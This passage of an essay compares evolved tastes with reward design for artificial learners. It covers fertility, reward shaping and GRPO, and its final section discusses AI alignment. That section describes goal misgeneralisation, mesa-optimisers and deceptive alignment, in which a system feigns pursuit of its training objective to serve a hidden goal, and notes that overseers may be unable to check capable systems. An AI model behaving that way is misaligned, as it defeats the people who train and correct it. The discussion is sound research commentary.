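The third explanation is based on custom. Researchers who study cultural evolution suppose that people evolved to imitate those with high status, because successful people usually do something worth copying. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes how this could reduce births. Influential people begin to have fewer children or have them later, and others copy their small families along with the rest of their way of life. Samuelson's forager makes the same mistake when she copies the meals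 of a neighbour whose wealth has nothing to do with the season.

Copying helps to explain why births have sometimes fallen before people became rich. Births fell much earlier in France than in Britain, although Britain was more industrial. Axios' *Historic first* (2026) lists Bangladesh, still a fairly poor country, among several populous countries where fertility has fallen below replacement since 2013.

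Brazil provides a sharper test, because the Globo television network reached different areas in different years, and the families in its soap operas were mostly small. In 2012 Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women in areas with the signal had fewer children, and that the effect was strongest among poorer women. Schooling and wages cannot easily explain why births fell where the signal arrived. But television may have changed more than ideas about family size, since viewers also saw city life and consumer goods that they might want instead of another child.

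The copying and mismatch explanations are compatible, since imitating successful people could itself be an evolved habit that now lowers fitness. But they lead to different predictions. If the cost of competitive schooling keeps families small, births should recover when that cost falls, whereas if people are following a norm, births could stay low long after the original reason for it has gone.

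### Whether large families will return

Where small families are the norm, selection still favours people who resist that norm. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but can only follow ways of life they have seen. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* notes that 80 per cent of people in the model prefer small families at the start. Even so, births stay high at first because nobody has an example to follow.

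Suppose that everyone has three children until a small-family way of life appears, and that the 80 per cent of people who adopt it have 1.5 each. The average drops to 1.8. If every child inherits its parents' preference, people who prefer large families make up a third of the next generation and half of the one after, so the average rises to 2.0 and then to 2.25, which is above replacement. In Kolk and colleagues' analysis, low fertility lasts only if new small-family ways of life keep appearing and attracting people who resisted the earlier ones.

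Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, base a forecast on this argument. The UN assumes that fertility in countries past the demographic transition settles around a long-run average. Collins and Page replace this assumption with a formula from animal breeding that uses the heritability of fertility, the share of the differences in fertility between people that comes from genetic differences. They set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates.

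Large families produce more children, so the average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as Collins and Page assume, the gap is exactly one child. Average fertility therefore rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation, or about one child per century. The following table gives their median projections for the end of this century.

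| | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

In the formula, fertility rises at the same speed whether a country starts at 1.9 or 1.0, and regardless of changes in rents, schools or customs. Collins and Richards (2012) made an earlier version of the argument in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, where they took a then-recent rise in births in developed countries as the start of the recovery. Births in the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries have since fallen again. World fertility, at 2.25, is already close to what Collins and Page projected for 2100. Selection could still be pushing fertility up while other changes push it down faster, but the recent data contradict the forecast that selection would dominate from the start.

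The heritability estimate also changes over time. Collins and Page cite Danish twin studies in which it was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Contraception and new choices allowed inherited differences to affect family size, and further changes could strengthen or weaken that effect. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link between the family sizes of parents and children was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation born in the late 1920s.

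In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) question the rebound because even groups with many children are having fewer, so the type that comes to predominate might still have fertility below replacement. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 of the groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, schooling and residence.

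Their other objection is that some children leave the high-fertility group. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of daughters who stay, is greater than 1. In Arenberg and colleagues' example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80 per cent stay, and women in the low-fertility group have 0.33, of whom a quarter switch groups. The population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation, even though daughters of large families tend to have large families. If 82 per cent stayed, it would grow by about 0.7 per cent. A positive correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility is therefore not enough to predict a recovery, and small errors in the share who stay could reverse the forecast.

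Some groups meet the condition easily. Amish women in North America have about six children, and roughly 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, which makes p × F about 2.5. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they kept doubling every twenty years or so, they would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years. Land, work and customs will surely change long before then, and Amish births may fall as they have in other groups.

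Arenberg and colleagues treat p, the share of children who stay in a high-fertility group, as fixed, or at least as low enough to keep p × F below 1. Selection could raise p. If susceptibility to outside norms is inherited, children who leave take it with them, and those who remain should become less likely to leave with each generation. Collins and Page similarly argue that people whose families are still growing have already adapted to contraception, low child mortality and women's paid work. One of them has since accepted, in a reply on Overcoming Bias, that whether fertility will return to replacement is a fair question needing more research. Forecasters would need to know whether p rises from one generation to the next, and few studies have followed such groups long enough to measure this.

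## Artificial learners with adjusted rewards

The designer of an artificial learner can adjust its reward much faster than natural selection can change a taste. She can simulate thousands of lives, each with a different reward, and keep the reward under which the learner did best. This helps only if the best reward to give the learner differs from the result the designer cares about, and experiments show that it often does.

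### Worms, fish and the length of a life

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates two rewards that engineers usually treat as one. The designer's reward scores how well the learner has done over its life, as fitness does. The learner's reward is the number used in its training. The designer chooses the learner's reward, R, from a set of candidates to maximise

E[U(h) | R],

where h is the history of a life spent learning from R, and U(h) is the total of the designer's reward over that life. If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best of them cannot do worse than it.

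To show how different the two rewards can be, Sorg simulated a creature that eats worms or fish. It lives on a grid of 36 squares, with endless worms in one corner, endless fish in another, and barriers in between. It can eat a fish only if it is carrying a worm, and it can carry only one worm at a time. The designer's reward is 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1 for each fish. Eating worms is easy to learn, because the creature only has to find them and stay there. To fish, it has to carry a worm past the barriers without eating it, catch the fish and go back for another worm.

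The creature learns by Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps an estimate of the total discounted reward to come for each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.1 it acts at random.

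Sorg adjusted the creature's reward just after eating a fish, just after eating a worm, and at all other times. He searched for the best combination of these three rewards separately for each length of life, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

| Length of life | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | What the creature learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | None | To eat worms |
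| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | To eat worms |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | To fish |

The creature needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In a shorter life, the reward for fish hardly matters. In a life of 20,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward discourages it from eating fish at all. This reverses the designer's ranking of worms and fish. In longer lives, the best reward discourages it from eating worms, so that it doesn't eat its bait.

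For comparison, Sorg also trained creatures on the designer's reward, adding the same constant to all three numbers and choosing the constant that gave the best results. The constant doesn't change how lives rank, but it affects early exploration. These creatures switched to fishing only once lives were about 40,000 steps long, and in longer lives they still ended up about 450 points (450 fish) behind.

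The best reward depends on the learner as well as on its surroundings. When Sorg made the creature act at random more often, it had more trouble carrying a worm without eating it, and its life had to be longer before the best reward switched to fish.

A reward that suits one length of life can therefore be a mismatch for another, even if nothing else changes. A creature that eats worms collects at most 1,040 points in 26,000 steps. To match this, a creature that starts fishing after 12,000 steps must then earn about 0.074 points a step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate it would collect about 2,800 points in 50,000 steps, while a creature with the reward designed for 25,000 steps would keep eating worms and collect at most 2,000.

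### Rewards for play and exploration

Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) asked whether a search for the best reward function would produce such behaviour in a simulated creature whose fitness depends only on eating.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a creature lives on a grid with two boxes, in corners that change from life to life. A closed box holds food, but the food escapes unless the creature eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised hunger by only 0.01 when the creature had just opened a box, and by 0.05 at most other times. The creature therefore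 spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it already knew its way around the grid when the food appeared. Some other reward functions made it keep both boxes open even more of the time, but then it spent too little time eating.

In the second experiment, a simulated bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors, out of sight until the bird gets there. The bird plans its route using a model of the world that assumes its current observations contain all the relevant information. The model therefore keeps predicting food where the bird last found some.

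| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so that the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| For eating, and more strongly for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird that values only food gets stuck and does worse than one that moves at random. A strong reward for actions it has not taken recently sends it through the corridors in turn, although its model is still wrong. Samuelson and Swinkels's taste for food similarly corrects behaviour without correcting the belief. Singh and colleagues and Sorg both cite Samuelson and Swinkels and address the same optimisation problem, but they find their rewards by trial, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels derive a condition that the best taste must meet.

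A designer can repair the learner instead of adjusting its reward, an option that selection may lack. A bird that remembered which corridors it had visited would need a novelty reward much less. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis present adjusted rewards as a way to make up for a learner's limits. Singh and colleagues add that a learner with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable method could do as well as possible with fitness alone as its reward.

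Trying thousands of rewards is practical only for small problems. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) instead treats the reward as a function with adjustable parameters and tunes them to increase the designer's total over the learner's whole lifetime. Researchers are still looking for rewards that work across many environments. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, reports some progress but notes that existing intrinsic rewards fail in characteristic ways. It suggests combining rewards that make up for one another's weaknesses.

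### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

An added reward can also make a learner worse at its task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding towards its goal. It rode in circles unless they penalised it for riding away. If a cyclist gains 1 point for each metre closer and loses nothing for each metre further away, it gains 5 points every time it rides five metres closer and then five metres back.

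The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) which added rewards avoid this problem. A designer first gives each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. She then adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long life that starts at s₀, the discounted additions are

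γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the added rewards have the same total whatever the learner does, and its best policy doesn't change. The cyclist loses on the way out what it earned on the way in. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make the wrong policy best in some environment.

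This technique is called potential-based reward shaping. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that it has the same effect as starting a Q-learner's estimates at Φ instead of zero. It gives the learner an initial guess, which further learning gradually replaces.

Rayo and Robson's taste is meant to change what the individual chooses, which shaping is designed to avoid. In the earlier example with two noisy signals, an individual that values only fitness gathers t/2 of a food, and the taste moves it to (s + t)/3. In a one-off choice like this, shaping would add the same −Φ(s₀) to the value of every amount, so the individual would still gather t/2. The taste changes the choice because its slope depends on the amount gathered.

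Whether a designer should use shaping or choose a reward freely depends on what limits the learner. If the learner needs only more experience to find the best policy, shaping can speed up learning without risk to the final result. Singh and colleagues' bird needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour, because its planning method leads it to the wrong policy however long it trains. Sorg shows that for some learners even the best shaping reward does worse than the best freely chosen reward. But a designer who chooses freely loses shaping's guarantee and has to test whether the new reward makes the learner go in circles.

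### Rewards compared with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same approach to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they hope for. They gave Q-learners the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the task's own reward, Q is the learner's current estimate for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The weight w₂ determines how much the learner compares r with its own expectations, and w₃ how much it compares r with the aspiration. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration that collected the most of r.

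The learners searched for food on a grid of 49 squares, earning 1 for each step on the food square. The table shows the average total of r for the best learner of each type.

| Setting | Task reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Learner moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
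| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helps because it encourages exploration. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the learner's estimate for it drops below zero. Squares it hasn't visited still have an estimate of zero, so it tries those next. A learner that receives only the task's reward has the same estimate for every empty square, so it wanders among them until it reaches the food by chance.

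In a task that never ends, a fixed aspiration lowers the value of every policy by ρ/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change which policy is best. For a Q-learner, it has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 when γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.9. Engineers call such high starting estimates optimistic initialisation and have long used them to encourage exploration. The two methods are identical for a fixed aspiration in an endless task with this starting value, although Dubey and colleagues report that comparing rewards with an aspiration cannot be reduced to optimistic initialisation.

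Comparison with expectations changes the target. Rearranging the update rule shows that a learner with weight w₂ behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-learner with rescaled rewards, a learning rate multiplied by 1 + w₂ and a discount factor divided by the same amount. The best learner in the last column for moving food had a w₂ of 0.1, which lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.90. A reward twenty steps away then keeps 12 per cent of its value instead of 82 per cent. This learner abandons an old feeding place sooner, partly because it never valued the place as highly. In an example with the food in one place, the value of the food square settles at 100 for the learner with the task's reward and at about 1 for a learner that uses both comparisons.

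The comparisons can also fail. If the aspiration is too low, the learner settles for empty squares. If it is too high, the learner's estimates for everything it has tried become too low. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some learners with an aspiration began to avoid the food, because eating sent them back to the start, and they had visited the squares there so often that their estimates for them were very low. In one run, a learner standing next to the food took three steps to reach it.

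Dubey and colleagues also tested learners that chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were nearly equal, comparison lowered the learners' experienced reward without improving their choices. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best fixed aspiration did worse than no aspiration (30,880 against 32,220 in total). An aspiration that kept rising did best, with 34,609, but the learner's experienced reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues tentatively treat experienced reward as happiness, and on that interpretation this learner became increasingly unhappy.

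The gains are partly due to comparison with weak learners, which explored only by occasionally acting at random. When the options' average payoffs stayed fixed, a standard method that favours uncertain options collected 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best changing aspiration and 4,384 for the plain learner.

These results resemble Rayo and Becker's model of happiness, but the mathematics is different. Dubey and colleagues' learners benefit from aspiration because they have to explore. Unlike Rayo and Becker's agents, they have no limits on happiness and can detect small differences. Dubey and colleagues describe the two explanations as complementary.

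### Subtracting an average

Engineers also adjust rewards because learning is slow or unstable when the numbers are very large or far from zero. If a learner earns about 1 per step and discounts future rewards by 0.999 per step, every situation is worth about 1,000, and good and bad situations may differ by only a few units. In 2024, Abhishek Naik, Yi Wan, Manan Tomar and Richard Sutton proposed reward centring, in which a learner in an endless task subtracts a running estimate of its average reward. The centred reward averages about zero however well the learner does, much as average happiness stays level in Rayo and Becker's model. Both adjustments use a limited scale to represent the differences that matter, but centring is not meant to change which policy is best.

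Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step can change the best policy when the learner controls how long the task lasts. Suppose it can earn a total of 1 by working for ten steps, or 0 by ending the task in one step. Subtracting 0.2 per step changes these totals to −1 and −0.2, so ending the task immediately becomes the better choice.

Language models learn by a different method, which adjusts the probabilities of their answers directly. If answer a has probability π(a) and reward r(a), the average training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

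Σ r(a)∇π(a),

where ∇π(a) is the direction that raises the probability of a fastest. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes this sum by −bΣ∇π(a). Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the ∇π(a) add up to zero, and the baseline has no effect on the average step. It does make individual steps less erratic. If all rewards lie between 99 and 101, a model without a baseline is pushed towards whatever answer it happened to sample, even a poor one.

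Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this idea in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which they introduced in 2024. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which all the answers share. Rayo and Becker's forager compares herself with her neighbours for the same reason, since a drought affects them all. In a group of eight, each answer's own reward makes up an eighth of the average it is compared with, which makes the average training step an eighth smaller but doesn't change its direction.

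### Dividing by a spread

Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. GRPO, however, divides by a different number for each question. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the model answers a question correctly with probability p. The standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so in a large group the average step for that question is

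∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

This is also the direction that raises 2 arcsin(√p) fastest. The model is therefore trained to increase the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across questions instead of the average success rate. Raising one question's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent increases its value of 2 arcsin(√p) by 0.44, while lowering another's from 60 to 50 per cent decreases its value by only 0.20. A change that does both raises the average the model is trained to increase, although the average success rate on the two questions falls from 75 to 74.5 per cent. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposed a version of GRPO without it.

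The distortion is worse when the reward depends on luck. Suppose a model forecasts the probability of an event that happens 70 per cent of the time, and its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without rescaling, the model does best by forecasting 70 per cent. Now suppose the forecasts in each group are close together. Higher forecasts score better when the event happens, and lower ones score better when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Because the upward push comes 70 per cent of the time, the model's forecast keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec reported in 2025 that GRPO makes language models overconfident in such tasks, and that removing the division corrects this.

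The adapting scale in Robson and colleagues' threshold model has a similar weakness. It ranks options with certain outcomes correctly but can distort choices between gambles. Its thresholds produce percentile ranks, however, whereas GRPO uses standard deviations.

Other learners divide rewards by a running standard deviation of past results. This is harmless if the standard deviation changes slowly and the same scaling applies to every reward. But training often includes a separate penalty, for example for moving too far from the original model, and rescaling only the reward changes its weight relative to that penalty. If the spread of rewards halves, the reward counts for twice as much against the penalty.

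An older method, clipping, changed the target more crudely. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program on dozens of Atari games and counted every positive reward as 1, so that the same training settings would work for every game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each counted as 1.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

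If a life ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, the chance of surviving t steps is γᵗ, which is the weight that a learner with discount factor γ gives to a reward t steps away. This is the mortality part of the evolutionary discount rate. The other part, population growth, does not apply because a learner has no descendants. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a death rate of 1 per cent per step and an expected life of about 100 steps.

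Engineers rarely choose the discount factor for this reason. Sorg's fishing creature used a discount factor of 0.99 but lived for up to 50,000 steps, and he judged it by its undiscounted total. He notes that in many environments Q-learning needs discounting to settle on stable estimates. In such cases, the discount factor adds another difference between the learner's goal and the designer's. GRPO usually gives a whole answer one score and doesn't discount within it.

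In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues built a learner based on Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic discounting, in which the danger is constant but unknown. Their method relies on the identity

∫ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t), taken from 0 to 1,

so a learner can discount hyperbolically by averaging estimates made with many different discount factors. Even ten factors work fairly well. With 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average weight on a reward nine steps away is 0.096, compared with an exact value of 0.1.

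In a small simulated world with a danger of unknown size, these estimates matched the true values better than estimates with a single discount factor. Fedus and colleagues also tested the method on Atari games. Learning with many discount factors at once often improved on a strong existing program, but this gain didn't depend on using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions, so the test gives little evidence that hyperbolic preferences are themselves useful.

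A learner that averages over discount factors with the same weights at every step, however long it has survived, can abandon its plans, like the person in Sozou's model who never lowers her estimate of the danger. To avoid this, it would have to give more weight to the higher discount factors after many safe steps.

### Matching the models with the techniques

Samuelson and Swinkels's penalty for leaving visible food is easy to build into an artificial learner's reward, because in reinforcement learning the reward can depend on the situation and the action. A designer can subtract 0.2 whenever the learner walks away from food in view, without changing its rewards for hunting.

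None of these techniques reproduces the effect of shared luck. For natural selection, it matters whether bad luck strikes each life separately or all of them at once, but a designer who maximises the average total over many simulated lives gets the same result either way.

| Economic model | Technique | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes that make up for missing knowledge | A learner's reward chosen separately from the designer's | The same optimisation problem, solved by formula in the models and mostly by search in the experiments |
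| Penalty for leaving visible food | Reward that depends on situation and action | The same mathematics |
| Reference point that follows past results | Reward centring and aspiration levels | A resemblance, since the learners' rewards have no upper or lower limit |
| Neighbours' average as a benchmark | Group average in GRPO | The same way of removing shared luck, but without limits on happiness |
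| Utility that adapts to the usual range of rewards | Dividing by a running or group standard deviation | A resemblance, since the models use percentile ranks |
| Impatience due to mortality | Discount factor | The same formula when the risk of death is constant and the population isn't growing |
| Hyperbolic discounting under unknown danger | Averaging over many discount factors | The same integral |
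| Mismatch | A reward designed for a different length of life | The same reasoning, with a different cause |

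## What the comparison with evolution says about trained AI systems

Many researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training favours programs that score well, but it might similarly produce programs that pursue goals other than what the score measures. These would be goals that nobody chose, unlike the rewards that Sorg and the other designers in the previous section gave their learners.

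### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this argument. A base optimiser is a process that searches for programs that do well on some criterion, called the base objective. In machine learning it is usually gradient descent, which changes each of a program's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its score. The resulting program may itself search through possible plans and pick the one that ranks highest on an internal scale. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and call its scale the mesa-objective, which, unlike the base objective, is not written by programmers.

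Many trained programs don't rank options on an internal scale. A plant, like a forager with built-in reflexes, follows heuristics that selection has tested, and a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that a program's behaviour appears to serve from the one it uses in its search. Robson and Samuelson make a similar distinction between representational and substantive utility.

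In one of their examples, a program learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in training, so you can't tell from the reward which one the program has learned. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained program often ran past it to the end.

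Human evolution is a second example. People don't care much how common their genes are, and they can do things their ancestors never did, so they can do badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that a system's goals can differ from the standard that selected it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the comparison much more weight in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, they point out that our ancestors had to eat before they were clever, and that genes could more easily connect an existing reward system to taste buds than to a concept like nutrition. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines a creature that eats only because it has worked out that food helps it reproduce, and so gives up sweets once they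 become harmful. He thinks such reasoning is too hard for evolution to build, which is close to Samuelson and Swinkels's view that tastes evolve more easily than beliefs.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarises the book's argument as the claim that knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. The economic models suggest that we can sometimes know more. They predict the direction and strength of a creature's tastes from what it could and could not observe, and we can then calculate what those tastes lead to in other circumstances. But the prediction requires facts about the creature's past that researchers can rarely measure.

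Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. Their complaint is fair about human evolution, because a single case can't show how often training goes wrong.

### Genomes, brains and training runs

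Quintin Pope thinks that even this single case is irrelevant. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he criticises the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while their alignment fails, as supposedly happened to humans. He says human learning takes place on two levels. Selection shapes a genome, which sets up a brain with its own reward signals, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, before selection makes one small change to the genome. Selection does not correct a person while they are learning the wrong thing, and the brain's reward signals are not defined in terms of fitness.

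Pope argues that the gap between human wants and fitness is a predictable result of this arrangement. To repeat it, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out the developer's aims, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Developers don't work this way, partly because it would waste computing power.

He also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. A person who grows up near a supermarket learns from the rewards available there, so ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs of similar systems. The usual worry about AI is different, because it concerns a single trained system that behaves differently after training.

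The economic models and Sorg's search for the best reward have the same two levels. In the economic models, selection sets the utility function and the individual works out how to satisfy it. Human tastes are therefore a close comparison for a designer who searches for a learner's reward, and a looser one for a language model whose parameters change directly in response to its score. But Pope's objection does not undermine the red-door example, which has only one level. Langosco's programs also pursued the wrong thing without a separate inner learner.

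Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. Evolution can still show that optimising for one thing sometimes produces a capable mind that wants another. The differences Pope identifies are a good reason not to use the size of the gap between human preferences and reproductive fitness to predict the gap in AI systems.

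Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and training differ, but think that the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released by Meta in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. They argue that a genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and that making people who really were good friends was a simple way to make people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so it depends less on this shortcut. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they also suggest that empathy began when our ancestors used their own brains as templates for predicting other people, which worked because the brains were alike.

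The same extra room could also help, because a process that can store detailed patterns need not rely on crude substitutes such as a taste for sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument shows that training need not produce honesty for the reason evolution did, but not that training will favour a convincing imitation, which depends on what the designers reward and what they can detect.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

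Designers choose what a system learns from and can change the reward when they dislike the result. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* therefore compares training to the breeding of dogs from wolves. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar comparison in 2022, guessing that people bred carefully for friendliness would stay friendly up to the highest levels of ability we now see, and that the breeding might fail only far beyond them.

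Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, since a breeder must wait for a useful mutation. But the essay concedes that a superintelligent animal with a dog's psychology might replace humans with owners it liked better. Breeders also select only on the behaviour they see. A dog can do little without its owner noticing, but people may not be able to check everything a more capable system does.

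### Whether people have left selection behind

Another reply is that humans have not strayed far from what evolution favours. Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, argued in 2023 that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever comes into existence and persists, of which genes are only one example. Humanity might spread to other galaxies and last an extremely long time, so she thinks people are doing astonishingly well by that standard, even with ancient urges and small families.

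In the models, success means growing faster than rival types in the same population. Selection will favour a type that does this even if it drives the whole population to extinction, because a type's growth factor does not include the survival of the species. By this measure, parents in rich countries who choose small families give up a large advantage.

Survival also helps with almost any other aim, so people would seek it whether or not selection had made fitness their goal. This is reassuring about AI only if human welfare is equally useful to a system with some other goal, and there is little reason to expect that. Grace's argument does reveal an ambiguity, however. If our descendants replaced DNA with some other material, past selection would not settle whether this counted as success, just as the reward in the red mazes does not settle what a program should do about blue doors.

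### Ignorance and changed surroundings

Wanting something other than the designer's objective can be good design, although people on both sides of the debate often treat it as a failure of optimisation. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, such a want makes up for a creature's ignorance. It becomes harmful when the creature learns the missing information or when its surroundings change.

The earlier example with two noisy signals shows how much each of these reduces fitness. (The calculation is the writer's own, not Rayo and Robson's.) In that example, gathering x units of a food gives fitness σx − x²/2, and the individual observes only the local signal t. The taste sx/2 − x²/4 leads it to gather the best amount, (s + t)/3, which gives an expected fitness of 1/3.

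Now suppose the individual learns s, perhaps from a book on nutrition, but keeps the taste. It expects σ to be (s + t)/3 and therefore maximises

(s + t)x/3 − x²/2 + sx/2 − x²/4.

The best x is (5s + 2t)/9 because the individual counts s twice, as does the one that inferred s from its craving. With s = 2 and t = 1, it gathers 1.33 units when the right amount is 1. Over many foods, σx averages 7/9 and x² averages 26/27, so expected fitness is 7/9 minus half of 26/27, or 8/27.

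Suppose instead that the individual never learns s, but the environment changes so that s is no longer connected with σ. The local signal is as informative as before. The table gives expected fitness in each case.

| | Wants only fitness | Also has the inherited taste |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only t, surroundings unchanged | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Knows s and t, surroundings unchanged | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Knows only t, s no longer informative | 0.25 | 0.11 |

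In the first row, the taste makes up for ignorance. In the second, it reduces the individual's fitness by 11 per cent, although the individual knows more than before. In the third, it reduces fitness by more than half. Telling the individual that the surroundings had changed would not alter its appetite or the amount it chooses, because it never used s as evidence.

A designer might give a robot a bonus for charging its battery, because the robot can't predict when it will run out of power. If the robot later learns to predict this, the bonus makes it charge too often. If engineers install a battery that lasts ten times as long, the same bonus does more harm. In both cases, removing the bonus fixes the problem if the robot's behaviour still depends on the current reward, but a robot that has finished training may keep charging too often.

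Further training would weaken the taste in the second row, but each reduction would improve fitness less than the one before. The taste lowers fitness by 0.037 at full strength, 0.013 at half strength and less than 0.001 at a tenth. Training could therefore end with a little of the taste left, which would do little harm until the surroundings changed.

Language models may need fewer such tastes, because they learn so much from text. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* notes that people took thousands of years to form the concept of genetic fitness, while a current language model can define it on request. But a system that knows what its designers want does not necessarily want it too. Hubinger and colleagues call one possible result deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other goal.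 Ignorance cannot explain the gap between that goal and the base objective, so the economic models give no reason to regard the gap as good design.

### Models trained with flawed rewards

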